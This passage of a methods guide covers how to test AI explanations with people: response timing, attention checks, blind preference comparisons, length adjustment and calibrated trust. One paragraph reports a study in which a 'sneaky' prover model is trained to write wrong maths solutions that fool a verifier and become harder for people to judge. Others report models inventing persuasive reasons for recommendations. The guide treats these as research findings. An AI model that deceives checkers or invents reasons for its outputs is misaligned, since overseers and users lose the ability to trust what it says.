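| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Participants chose how long to spend, so this doesn't mean that thinking longer made them do worse. They probably spent longer on the harder cases, and they did spend longer when the AI disagreed with them. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of it.

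The quick final choices also don't show that people learned anything from the explanations. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students, so anyone who accepted every suggestion without reading would have scored 73%. The first choices are better evidence of effort, because people made them before seeing the AI's suggestion and got about 65% right even when they took less than two seconds.

People spent longest on text and bar chart explanations, and these formats also made them more likely to switch to the AI's choice. Among people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% switched when they were right and the AI was wrong. The extra time they spent on the text did little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

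### An instruction that 87% of people missed

In the second round of their study, which tested texts and bar charts, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the option that went against both the data and the AI's suggestion. This was an attention check, and 87% of the people who saw it failed. The researchers at first concluded that almost nobody had taken the study seriously.

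Spillner and colleagues changed their minds after looking at the rest of the data. There was no separate group of suspiciously fast participants, quick decisions were about as accurate as slow ones, and the online participants did about as well as people in an earlier lab trial. The check was also in the easiest of the 15 tasks. Everyone who saw it had already chosen the right option and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read an explanation. The researchers concluded that the instruction was too well hidden. It tested whether people read every explanation in full, and people could skip some of that reading while still trying to make the right decisions.

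Excluding everyone who failed would also have biased the comparison between formats. Only people shown texts or bar charts could fail, so the study would have compared the most attentive 13% of those participants with everyone in the other two groups. A check is fair only if people in every group have the same chance of failing it, so it can't be part of the explanation.

Ordinary attention checks can also exclude people whose data are usable. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one of three checks on attention and honesty. The explanations raised self-rated understanding by 0.38 points among the 75 who passed all three, close to the 0.35 points for the whole sample. The researchers had planned to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the smaller group as a cross-check.

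The returns questions that have the same answer under both readings, such as the one about a blue pump, are already a fair check. Every group can work them out from the assistant's answer, and no one has to follow a strange instruction.

### Shorter explanations on a small screen

Explanations take time to read, so *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shortening them helps, using 44 participants and a smartwatch simulated on a computer screen. Participants watched 30-second videos filmed from another person's point of view and imagined being that person. An AI then recommended an action on their phone or watch, such as searching for a cooking video, which they could accept or dismiss. The researchers measured the time from the end of the video to that choice.

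Each participant tried four versions. One had no explanation, one explained the recommendation in ordinary sentences, and one replaced the sentences with four short labels for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using. The last version showed these labels automatically when the AI had low confidence in its recommendation and otherwise hid them behind a button.

| Version | Extra time compared with no explanation |
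|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 seconds |
| Short labels, always shown | 1.9 seconds |
| Short labels, sometimes hidden | 2.7 seconds |

People took 2.7 seconds less with the labels than with the sentences, and said the labels took less effort to read. Some of the difference may come from the layout, since people had to scroll to see all of the sentences. Hiding the labels behind a button didn't reduce the average time, perhaps because some people pressed it to read them.

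It isn't clear that people understood the labels faster. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding but included no comprehension questions. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation. When the labels were always visible, people accepted about seven percentage points more recommendations than with sentences or no explanation. The study didn't score whether the accepted recommendations were good, so people may have understood the AI's reasons quickly or simply agreed more readily. Some participants wanted the detail that the labels left out.

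### Giving everyone the same amount of time

Researchers can also set a time limit and compare how many people answer correctly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave people a limited time to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were right. They used this to measure legibility, by which they mean how clear and easy to check a solution is.

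When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check in the time available. They then tried training with two models. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The larger model, the prover, alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it earned the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned the most for incorrect solutions that did so.

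As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to get right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

A time limit prevents participants from trading speed for accuracy as they choose, but the result depends on where researchers set the limit. These invented figures show the share of people who reach the intended reading of the returns policy:

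| Time limit | Answer alone | With right explanation | Clear twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| 10 seconds | 54% | 75% | 93% |
| 20 seconds | 55% | 93% | 95% |

When people have five seconds to respond, the explanation looks almost useless. Reading the answer, the explanation and the question takes 7.5 seconds at 240 words a minute, so most people run out of time. When they have 20 seconds, the explanation is nearly as good as rewriting the sentence. Researchers measuring how quickly people understand should therefore randomly assign several time limits. They should also report how many people didn't respond in time, because running out of time doesn't mean someone misunderstood.

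A time limit may also change which explanation works best. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) studied a related limit, on how much information a person can process, in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They simulated users who predicted an AI's decision from numbers showing how much each fact counted for or against it. One user combined all the numbers, while another used only the two largest.

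Suppose an AI scores a loan applicant +4 for income, −3 for debts, −1 for a missed bill and −1 for a recently opened account. The total is −1, so it refuses the loan. A person who looks only at income and debts gets +1 and predicts approval. In simulations, Nofshin and colleagues found that the value of a shorter explanation depended on how much the user could process. They also report that people engaged less with complex explanations when their capacity was limited. If a deadline has the same effect, a short explanation could do better than a long one in a timed test but worse when people can read at their own pace.

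### Dealing with very long times

Response times are usually skewed, with most short and a few very long. Suppose ten readers take 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 115 seconds. The mean is 20 seconds, longer than nine of them took, while the median is 9.5. For the final decisions that Spillner and colleagues timed, the mean was 13.2 seconds, also more than twice the median.

Researchers often reduce the influence of very long times by analysing the logarithm of each time. Averaging the logarithms of the ten times above and converting back gives 11.8 seconds. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios between times. In the mixed model that Spillner and colleagues used, the coefficient for text explanations was 1.381, so text multiplied the time by about four (e^1.381 ≈ 3.98).

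A coefficient converts to a percentage differently when the predictor is also a logarithm. The coefficient linking the times for the first and final choices was 0.234, and the paper reports that the final choice took 26% longer when the time for the first one doubled. But if both times are in natural logarithms, doubling the first time multiplies the final time by 2^0.234, or 1.18, an increase of 18%. The 26% figure comes from e^0.234, which applies when the first time is 2.7 times as long.

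Ratios also describe reading time poorly. An explanation that takes 3.5 seconds to read adds 88% to a four-second decision but only 18% to a 20-second one. Researchers should report the difference between the medians in seconds as well as the ratio.

Researchers often exclude very long times because some come from people who have stopped working on the task. Lage and colleagues removed six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. Marusich and colleagues removed 145 of 6,400 responses (2.3%) because their times were more than three standard deviations above the same person's average.

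The rule that excludes times more than three standard deviations above a person's average works only if each person answers enough questions. With ten or fewer responses per person, no time can exceed that limit, however long it is. For example, if someone takes ten seconds on each of nine questions and ten minutes on the tenth, the long time raises their average to 69 seconds and their standard deviation to 187 seconds. The ten-minute response is then only 2.85 standard deviations above the average, so it is kept.

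A fixed cut-off, such as dropping every time over 30 seconds, will usually remove more responses from the group with more text to read, which makes the explanation seem quicker to understand than it is. Researchers should set the cut-off in advance, report how many responses it removes from each group, and repeat the analysis without it. Excluding very fast responses is also risky. In Spillner and colleagues' study, a two-second minimum would have removed the final choices that were most often right.

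Researchers can detect some interruptions by recording when a participant leaves the study's browser tab. They can then subtract the time away or analyse those responses separately. But the participant may have left to look up the returns policy, which is part of the task if the study is about checking answers. Putting the policy page inside the study makes it easier to tell checking from a break, although researchers still won't know if someone has picked up their phone.

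### Combining speed and accuracy in one score

Suppose people answer a question with two options under two versions of an explanation. With version A, 80% are right and the average time is 20 seconds. With version B, 70% are right and the average time is 14 seconds. One way to combine these figures is to calculate right answers per minute:

- **Version A:** 0.80 × 60 / 20 = 2.4
- **Version B:** 0.70 × 60 / 14 = 3.0

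Version B wins, but this score rewards guessing. Someone who clicks at random every two seconds will give 15 right answers a minute without reading anything. The usual correction for guessing leaves 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for version A and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for version B:

- **Version A:** 0.60 × 60 / 20 = 1.80
- **Version B:** 0.40 × 60 / 14 = 1.71

After the correction, version A wins, and someone who clicks at random scores zero. But version A's lead is small enough that version B would win again, with a corrected score of 1.85, if it took 13 seconds instead of 14. The correction also still treats people who misread an ambiguous answer as if they had guessed and got it wrong.

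Neither score accounts for how serious a mistake is. Suppose customers value their time at £12 an hour, and those who misunderstand the policy each waste £4 on postage. Version B saves each customer six seconds, worth 2p, but its ten extra mistakes per 100 customers cost an average of 40p per customer, so version A is much better for the shop's customers. For someone choosing between two films, a mistake might matter so little that the faster version would be better. Researchers should report accuracy and time separately, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

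### What a fast answer can mean

A customer who quickly answers the question about a grey pump may have understood the policy, skimmed it and guessed, or taken one reading without noticing the other. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can time people reading the clear twin, which has only one meaning, and use that as a baseline for readers of the ambiguous answer. They can then check how those readers answered the questions that separate the two readings.

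| Responses | Time compared with the clear twin | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the intended reading | About the same | Understood, perhaps without noticing the other reading |
| Fit the other reading | About the same | Settled on the wrong reading without noticing the intended one |
| Fit neither reading | Much faster | Skimmed or guessed |
| Fit either reading | Much slower | Noticed both readings and had to choose |

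These are only likely explanations, since a slow reader may have been distracted and a fast one may have noticed both meanings at once. Asking people afterwards whether they saw a second meaning would help, although the question may prompt some of them to find one.

An explanation can be useful even when it slows people down. Suppose two customers would each answer in nine seconds without an explanation, but one would choose the intended reading and the other would confidently choose the wrong one. With the explanation, both take 12 seconds and both are right. Their times are identical, even though the first customer spent three extra seconds on something they already understood and the second avoided a mistake.

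## Running a blind preference comparison

People may not want to read an explanation even if it helps them understand an answer. To find out which version of an answer people prefer, researchers show them two side by side and hide the source of each. For example, they could compare the ambiguous answer about blue filters and pumps with the same answer followed by the correct explanation.

Participants in the preference comparison see both versions, so they should either be a separate group from those who take the comprehension test or choose only after finishing the test.

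### What to hide and what to ask

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, cite earlier work in which people preferred predictions labelled as human to identical ones labelled as AI. Researchers should therefore hide the model's name, the name of the condition and the hypothesis. "We are comparing two ways of writing an answer" is a safer introduction than "We are testing whether explanations help." The rest of the protocol is short:

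1. Give both texts the same font and layout, and call them "Text 1" and "Text 2".
2. For each participant, randomise the order of the pairs and the side on which each version appears.
3. Ask one question, worded the same way every time.
4. Record the choice, the side, the position in the sequence and the length of both texts.
5. After the last pair, check whether the blinding worked, then tell participants what the study was about.

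The wording of the question matters because participants can find one text clearer and another more useful or more trustworthy. A customer with a blue pump may find the explained version clearer but the short one more useful, since both readings allow the return. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations on six statements. Average agreement was lowest, at 3.13 out of 5, for whether the explanation convinced them to watch the film, and highest, at 3.78, for whether it would help them spot wrong recommendations. For the returns policy, a suitable question is "Which text makes it clearer what you can return?", because asking only which text is "better" leaves each participant to decide what that means.

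Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. Suppose 400 people each compare one pair. The explained version gets 168 votes, the plain one gets 112, and 120 people have no preference. The explained version wins 60% of the decisive votes but only 42% of all responses. If the researchers had forced everyone to choose and the undecided people had split evenly, it would have won 57%. If researchers allow ties and report how many there were, readers can calculate all three percentages. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on AI answers in France, fits its statistical model to decisive votes only. This is common, but it leaves out how many people had no preference.

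### Checking whether people can tell the versions apart

In a blind comparison between an answer alone and an answer with an explanation, participants don't know the source of either text, but they can see that one has an extra sentence. Comparing the right explanation with a placebo of the same length hides the condition better. Style can also reveal the condition. If one system always uses bullet points, a participant who liked its first answer can recognise its later ones.

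The simplest way to check the blinding is to tell participants at the end that one text in each pair came from a new version of the assistant, and ask them which one. If the blinding worked, about half should guess right. If 64 of 100 do, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 73%, which excludes 50%, so something probably helped them tell the versions apart.

Participants may be guessing which version is new based only on their preference. If everyone assumes that the text they like is the new one, and 60% prefer the explained version, 60% will guess right without recognising anything.

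A recognition test checks whether people can tell which system wrote a text. Researchers show a separate group a few texts from system X and a few from system Y, then a new pair, and ask which text came from X. The group has to be separate because this training teaches people to look for the differences that the main study is meant to hide. If people do better than chance, they are recognising the source by its length or style, and researchers can give both systems' texts the same formatting and repeat the test.

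### Separating the preference from the side

People may favour the text on one side whatever it contains. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, offers a way to separate this habit from their preference between versions. It gives each version a score, θ, and predicts choices from the difference between scores. In the form used by *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), the probability that people choose version i over version j is

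P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so researchers can set one score to zero or make the scores average zero.

*DIAL* (2026) notes that the model can also include the order in which people see the versions. For two versions side by side, let d be the explained version's lead in score and s the advantage of being on the left. If p is the share of people who choose the explained version, then

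ln(p / (1 − p)) = d + s when it is on the left

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d − s when it is on the right

Suppose people choose the explained version 68% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right.

- **Left:** d + s = ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.754
- **Right:** d − s = ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.080
- **Preference:** d = (0.754 + 0.080) / 2 = 0.417
- **Side effect:** s = (0.754 − 0.080) / 2 = 0.337

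Putting d into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 60%, the share who would choose the explained version if the side it appeared on had no effect. Putting s into it gives 58%, the share who would choose the left-hand text if the two texts were identical.

Averaging 68% and 52% also gives 60%, so the model adds little when each version appears equally often on each side. But if the explained version had been on the left in 80% of the comparisons, its raw share would have overstated the preference at about 65%, while the model would still have given 60%.

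With 200 independent choices for each side, the 95% interval around that 60% runs from about 55% to 65%. The interval is wider if each person makes several choices, because of the design effect. Leaderboards that rank AI models by public votes often use the same statistical model in different units. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an AI model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of votes between them. On that scale, a d of 0.417 is about 72 points.

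The effect of a response's position can be much smaller in real studies than in this example. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models that judged the same kind of pairs, chose it over 60% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response among human annotators, but stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, a possibility that random ordering rules out.

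Another way to measure the effect is to show the same pair in both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used 15 pairs of texts for each instruction, presented each pair in both orders, and counted how many choices showed a bias. In a study of explanations, it is safer to give the two orders to different people, since someone who recognises a pair may repeat their earlier choice to be consistent.

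### Matching the length

The explained version of the returns answer has 24 words and the plain one has 10, so some people may choose the longer one just because it looks more thorough. *RSI Arena* estimated the effect of length on human votes in two stages. The coefficient was 0.169 in the first stage, with an interval that included zero. In the second stage it was 0.394 (95% interval 0.242 to 0.559), so longer answers won more often when other measured features of style were equal.

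To adjust for length, researchers can add a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses the relative difference:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

For the returns answer, the difference in length divided by the combined length is (24 − 10) / (24 + 10) = 0.41. The statistical model multiplies this by a coefficient estimated from the votes. The adjustment fails if every explanation adds about the same share of words, because researchers then can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of writing more. They need some pairs in which the lengths match.

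The placebo from the earlier design provides them, since it also brings the answer to 24 words. These invented results have already been corrected for the side effect:

| Comparison | Words | Share choosing the version named first | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right explanation against answer alone | 24 and 10 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Right explanation against placebo | 24 and 24 | 54% | 0.16 |

When the lengths are matched, the preference falls from 60% to 54%. If each figure came from 200 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval around 54% would run from about 47% to 61%. That range includes 50%, so the researchers couldn't conclude that people preferred the explanation for its content.

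If one score per version is enough, the two results also predict that the placebo should beat the answer alone by 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26 and win 56% of the time. Researchers can test this with a third comparison. If the placebo wins only 40% of the time, people dislike empty text and the three results don't fit on one scale, so the researchers should report each comparison separately.

*What Wins a Vote?* warns that the preference remaining after an adjustment for presentation is not "pure skill", since the adjustment can only cover features that somebody measured. Length may also be part of what makes an explanation good, because it takes words to say which items have to be blue. It is therefore worth reporting both the 60% preference for the texts as customers would see them and the 54% preference for texts of equal length.

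### Trust in one answer and trust in a comparison

People can report the same trust in two answers and still prefer one when they see them together. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a news reporter finalising a headline with help from AI. The researchers used GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, to write 11 kinds of response. Some contained only a headline, and others added reasons before or after it. Some of the reasons were deliberately false. One kind of response opened with a claim to have thought deeply but gave no reasons.

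Participants first rated each response on its own, saying how far they agreed that it made sense, that it helped them decide and that they trusted the assistant. The three ratings did not differ significantly between kinds of response (p = 0.60 for trust), and the average was close to 4 out of 5.

When participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, most of the differences became significant. They ranked responses with explanations above the one with only a claim of deep thought, and false explanations below genuine ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may notice a misleading explanation when they can compare it with others, but miss it when they see it alone.

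Someone who gives two answers 4 out of 5 can still prefer one of them, so equal ratings are compatible with a ranking that favors one answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated equally helpful. Ranking also makes people order the responses even if they see little difference between them, so a consistent preference may still be small.

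The headline study is weaker evidence that explanations raise trust. In its ranking, the response without reasons claimed deep thought, and some participants said this claim made them distrust it. Explanations therefore ranked above an unsupported claim of deep thought, but they might not have ranked above a headline alone. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that participants faced no real uncertainty, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires it.

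Customers normally see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers are a better guide to how they would react. The side-by-side test is more useful when the shop needs to choose between two drafts.

### What preferred explanations have in common

Several studies have compared people's preferences or raters' scores with how accurate or useful the explanations were. Length and fluency often affected those judgments more than accuracy or usefulness did.

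In a study by Wardatzky and colleagues, participants rated explanations of film recommendations one at a time rather than choosing between them. They gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer (a rank correlation of 0.46) and to ones that were harder to read. The highest-rated kind, averaging 3.63 out of 5, came from a prompt that gave the model no information about the viewer's history or how the system had chosen the film, so the model made up the reasons. The lowest-rated kind, averaging 3.12, used the system's actual route to the recommendation. It was also the shortest, at about 28 words, which may account for some of the difference in ratings.

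However, people sometimes prefer less text. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), users solved maths and trivia questions with the help of plans written by language models. Brevity often predicted which plan people preferred, but not which one helped. Their preferences identified the more helpful of two plans with less than 63% accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of length in their own study rather than assume its direction.

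Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, ran something close to a blind preference test. Their 29 participants watched a simulated rescue agent and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They also compared pairs of explanations, labelled Option A and Option B in random order, and said which was more helpful for understanding the next move. The researchers used a language model to write explanations from two kinds of information:

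- **Rules:** the steps in a decision tree that imitated the agent and led to its current move.
- **Examples:** a sample of the agent's past situations and moves.

The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with rule-based explanations as with the other kind. If half the predictions were right with the other kind, 93% would be right with the rule-based ones. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two. They did prefer a human expert's explanations to the rule-based ones, although the expert's explanations didn't lead to significantly better predictions.

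In interviews, some participants said they knew that an explanation based on examples didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they liked it as much or more because it could be true of a different agent. Similarly, a customer could like an explanation that says only blue pumps can be returned, because it would make sense for another shop.

Preference was of some use in that study. Participants clearly preferred the rule-based explanations, and predicted better with them, than a fixed template that listed the same rules. They could tell that the template was clumsy by reading it, but they had to compare a fluent explanation with what the agent did to see that it was wrong.

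Some researchers use language models to rate explanations, but those ratings can also fail to predict whether people benefit. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. Language models had rated the explanations from the researchers' automated system above those from simpler methods. In a trial with 144 learners, however, people who read the system's explanations did no better than people who learned from examples and feedback alone. The learners didn't rate the explanations, so the study can't show whether they liked them. Short explanations by experts did help people who had done well on their first question, but this comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

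Lukassen and colleagues, who also used language models as judges, report that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks. This is less clear from their first experiment alone. When the models already had the underlying data, adding an explanation changed accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2% and average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, but neither change was significant. Most of the rise in confidence came earlier, when the researchers added the data.

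### When preference and performance agree

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, 30 participants directed a simulated car through a city with an assistant that gave wrong directions about 30% of the time. They preferred plain-language explanations to highlighted images, and followed less of the wrong advice when it came with plain-language explanations.

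One likely reason is that participants ranked the explanations after nine trips in which they saw the results of their choices. A wrong turn could lead to a roadblock and send them back to the same junction. The researchers had also trained them to spot signs of bad advice, such as a mention of the weather, and those signs may have been easier to notice in a sentence than in an image. Most blind comparisons of text don't give people feedback or training.

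The agreement also held only on average, and people who preferred a particular format did not do best with it. In a follow-up study with 60 people, one version of the assistant chose formats to suit each person's stated preferences, while another balanced those preferences against the risk of a mistake. People gave the first version more positive feedback as they used it, but also accepted more wrong advice from it.

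The relationship between trust and performance also depends on how often the AI is right. In Pafla and colleagues' study, 136 people answered questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. People who trusted it more, or were more satisfied with its explanations, tended to perform worse. Someone who accepted every answer from this AI would score only 50%, so distrust helps. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who trusted it more might perform better, even if its explanations were no better.

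Preference is therefore most likely to agree with performance when people can see which version helps. Researchers can test this by having people choose twice. In the returns study, participants would first choose between the two versions. They would then answer test questions about new ambiguous answers, seeing some in one version and some in the other, and find out after each question whether they were right. Then they would choose again. If the share choosing explanations rises from 60% to 75%, some people have probably learned from experience what the explanations are for. A control group that gets the same questions without feedback would show whether familiarity alone has the same effect.

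### What a blind choice leaves out

Blinding prevents the source's name from affecting readers' preferences, but it also withholds useful information. For example, a shop's assistant might promise a customer a refund that the shop then refuses. The customer would have good reason to distrust the assistant's next answer, but couldn't use that experience in a blind test because they wouldn't know which text came from the assistant.

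A blind comparison limits what researchers can learn about trust. Sharma and colleagues cite an account by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in which people judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. A single paragraph about pumps may give some impression of ability, but it can hardly show whether the shop means well or keeps its promises. Even if researchers ask which answer is "more trustworthy", a blind choice measures the appeal of the text, while trust in a system also depends on its reputation and on what has happened to people who used it.

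To measure the effect of reputation, researchers can show a second group the same pairs with names attached. They might attribute one text to the shop's assistant and the other to its staff, assigning the names at random. Suppose people choose the explained version 66% of the time when it is attributed to the staff and 54% when it is attributed to the assistant. The same calculation as for the side effect gives a preference of about 60% for the explained text, and shows that people would choose the staff's version of two identical texts about 56% of the time.

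## Testing whether trust matches correctness

A customer can trust a shop's AI assistant too much or too little, depending on how often it is right. To test whether this trust is justified, researchers have to compare how people respond to the assistant's correct answers with how they respond to its incorrect ones. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often people follow the assistant can show this difference.

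### What a rating or an acceptance rate misses

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, along with an AI's answers. Some students also saw the AI's explanations, and others saw the probability the AI assigned to each option. Students with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 47.0% for those with probabilities. Their average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.00 out of 5, and trust did not differ significantly between groups. With only 20 people per group, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Even a clear rise in average trust wouldn't have shown that students trusted the AI's right answers more than its wrong ones.

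Counting how often people rely on the AI has the same weakness. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. In the last part, participants chose for each house between the AI's estimate and their own. When they had full details of the house, people who received explanations giving ranges of values that would change the AI's prediction chose the AI more often than people without explanations, which the researchers interpret as greater trust. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so using the AI more was probably sensible on average. But the comparison doesn't separate houses that the AI priced well from those it priced badly, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped people decide when to rely on it.

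### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Suppose two customers each judge 20 answers from the assistant, ten true and ten false, and each accepts 12 of them.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False answers accepted | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Overall acceptance | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| False trust | 25% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 0 |
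| Response bias (c) | −0.38 | −0.25 |

Customers A and B have the same overall acceptance rate, but only customer A can usually tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Measuring the acceptance rate separately for correct answers (H) and incorrect answers (F) shows this difference.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are incorrect. Customer A accepted three false answers, which were 30% of the false answers but 25% of the answers A accepted, so A's false trust is 25%. The measure doesn't count rejected answers, so someone who accepts one true answer and rejects the other 19 has no false trust, despite rejecting nine true answers.

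Two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separate the ability to tell answers apart from a general readiness to accept them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.3) is −0.524. For customer A, d′ is 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81, and c is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and a negative d′ means they accept incorrect ones more often. If an explanation makes someone accept more answers of both kinds, c falls while d′ may stay the same. The formulas cannot be used when someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.

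These measures don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, since a customer may already know the policy. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-Based Advice?*, propose measures that use a decision made before the advice and another made after it:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which they switched to the AI's answer.
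- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

A person who followed the AI whenever it was right and never when it was wrong would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the student dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with no AI experience who read text explanations scored 76.7% on relative AI reliance but 26.7% on relative self-reliance.

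These scores also depend on how firmly people hold their first answer. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% if they had been most confident. Asking people to commit to an answer may also make them more attached to it, which could raise relative self-reliance without improving their judgement.

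### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

People's trust is calibrated if their confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers that customers call 80% likely to be true should be true. Calibration doesn't require people to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant is right half the time, a customer who calls every answer 50% likely to be true is perfectly calibrated but has a d′ of 0. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which displaying the AI's confidence improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

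Explanations can make people more confident in a model's answers than their accuracy justifies. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI's answer raised students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

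Confidence ratings from 1 to 7 can't test calibration directly, because a 5 doesn't stand for any particular percentage. They can still show whether confidence falls when accuracy does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who read explanations without sources rated their confidence in their final answers 5.26 when the AI was correct and 5.47 when it was incorrect, although their accuracy was 78.2% and 17.2% respectively.

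### Five ways to present an answer to a hard problem

Palod and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation help people judge answers they can't check. They randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five groups, and each person judged the AI model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set.

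One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, or a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote both kinds of explanation without knowing whether the answer was right. For an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the arguments against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as misusing a symmetry rule, rather than actual ones.

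The paper reports recall, which is the acceptance rate for correct answers (H), and precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct. Since each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the acceptance rate for incorrect answers is

F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only answers, F = 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533 = 0.534. The values of F, d′ and c below are calculated from the paper's rounded figures, and the paper does not report them.

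| Group | Accepted correct answers | Accepted incorrect answers | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 46.7% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 52% | 44.6% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 43.8% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 42.1% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

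Other tables in the paper give slightly different rates, by up to about 1.5 percentage points.

People who saw a reasoning trace and people who saw a two-sided explanation were equally accurate, at 60.4%, and had almost the same d′. They differed mainly in c, as people with reasoning traces accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. All five groups had a negative c, meaning that they leaned towards accepting answers, even though this brought no financial advantage because half of the answers were wrong and each correct judgement earned the same $0.25.

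The study is too small to rank the groups. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.19, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.56 for answers alone and from 0.18 to 0.90 for two-sided explanations. Even the largest difference, between reasoning traces and answers alone, has an interval from about −0.14 to 0.90, which includes zero. These calculations treat every judgement as independent, but each person made eight, so the true intervals are probably wider. The study would need roughly 110 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between two-sided explanations and answers alone, or more if each person's judgements are correlated.

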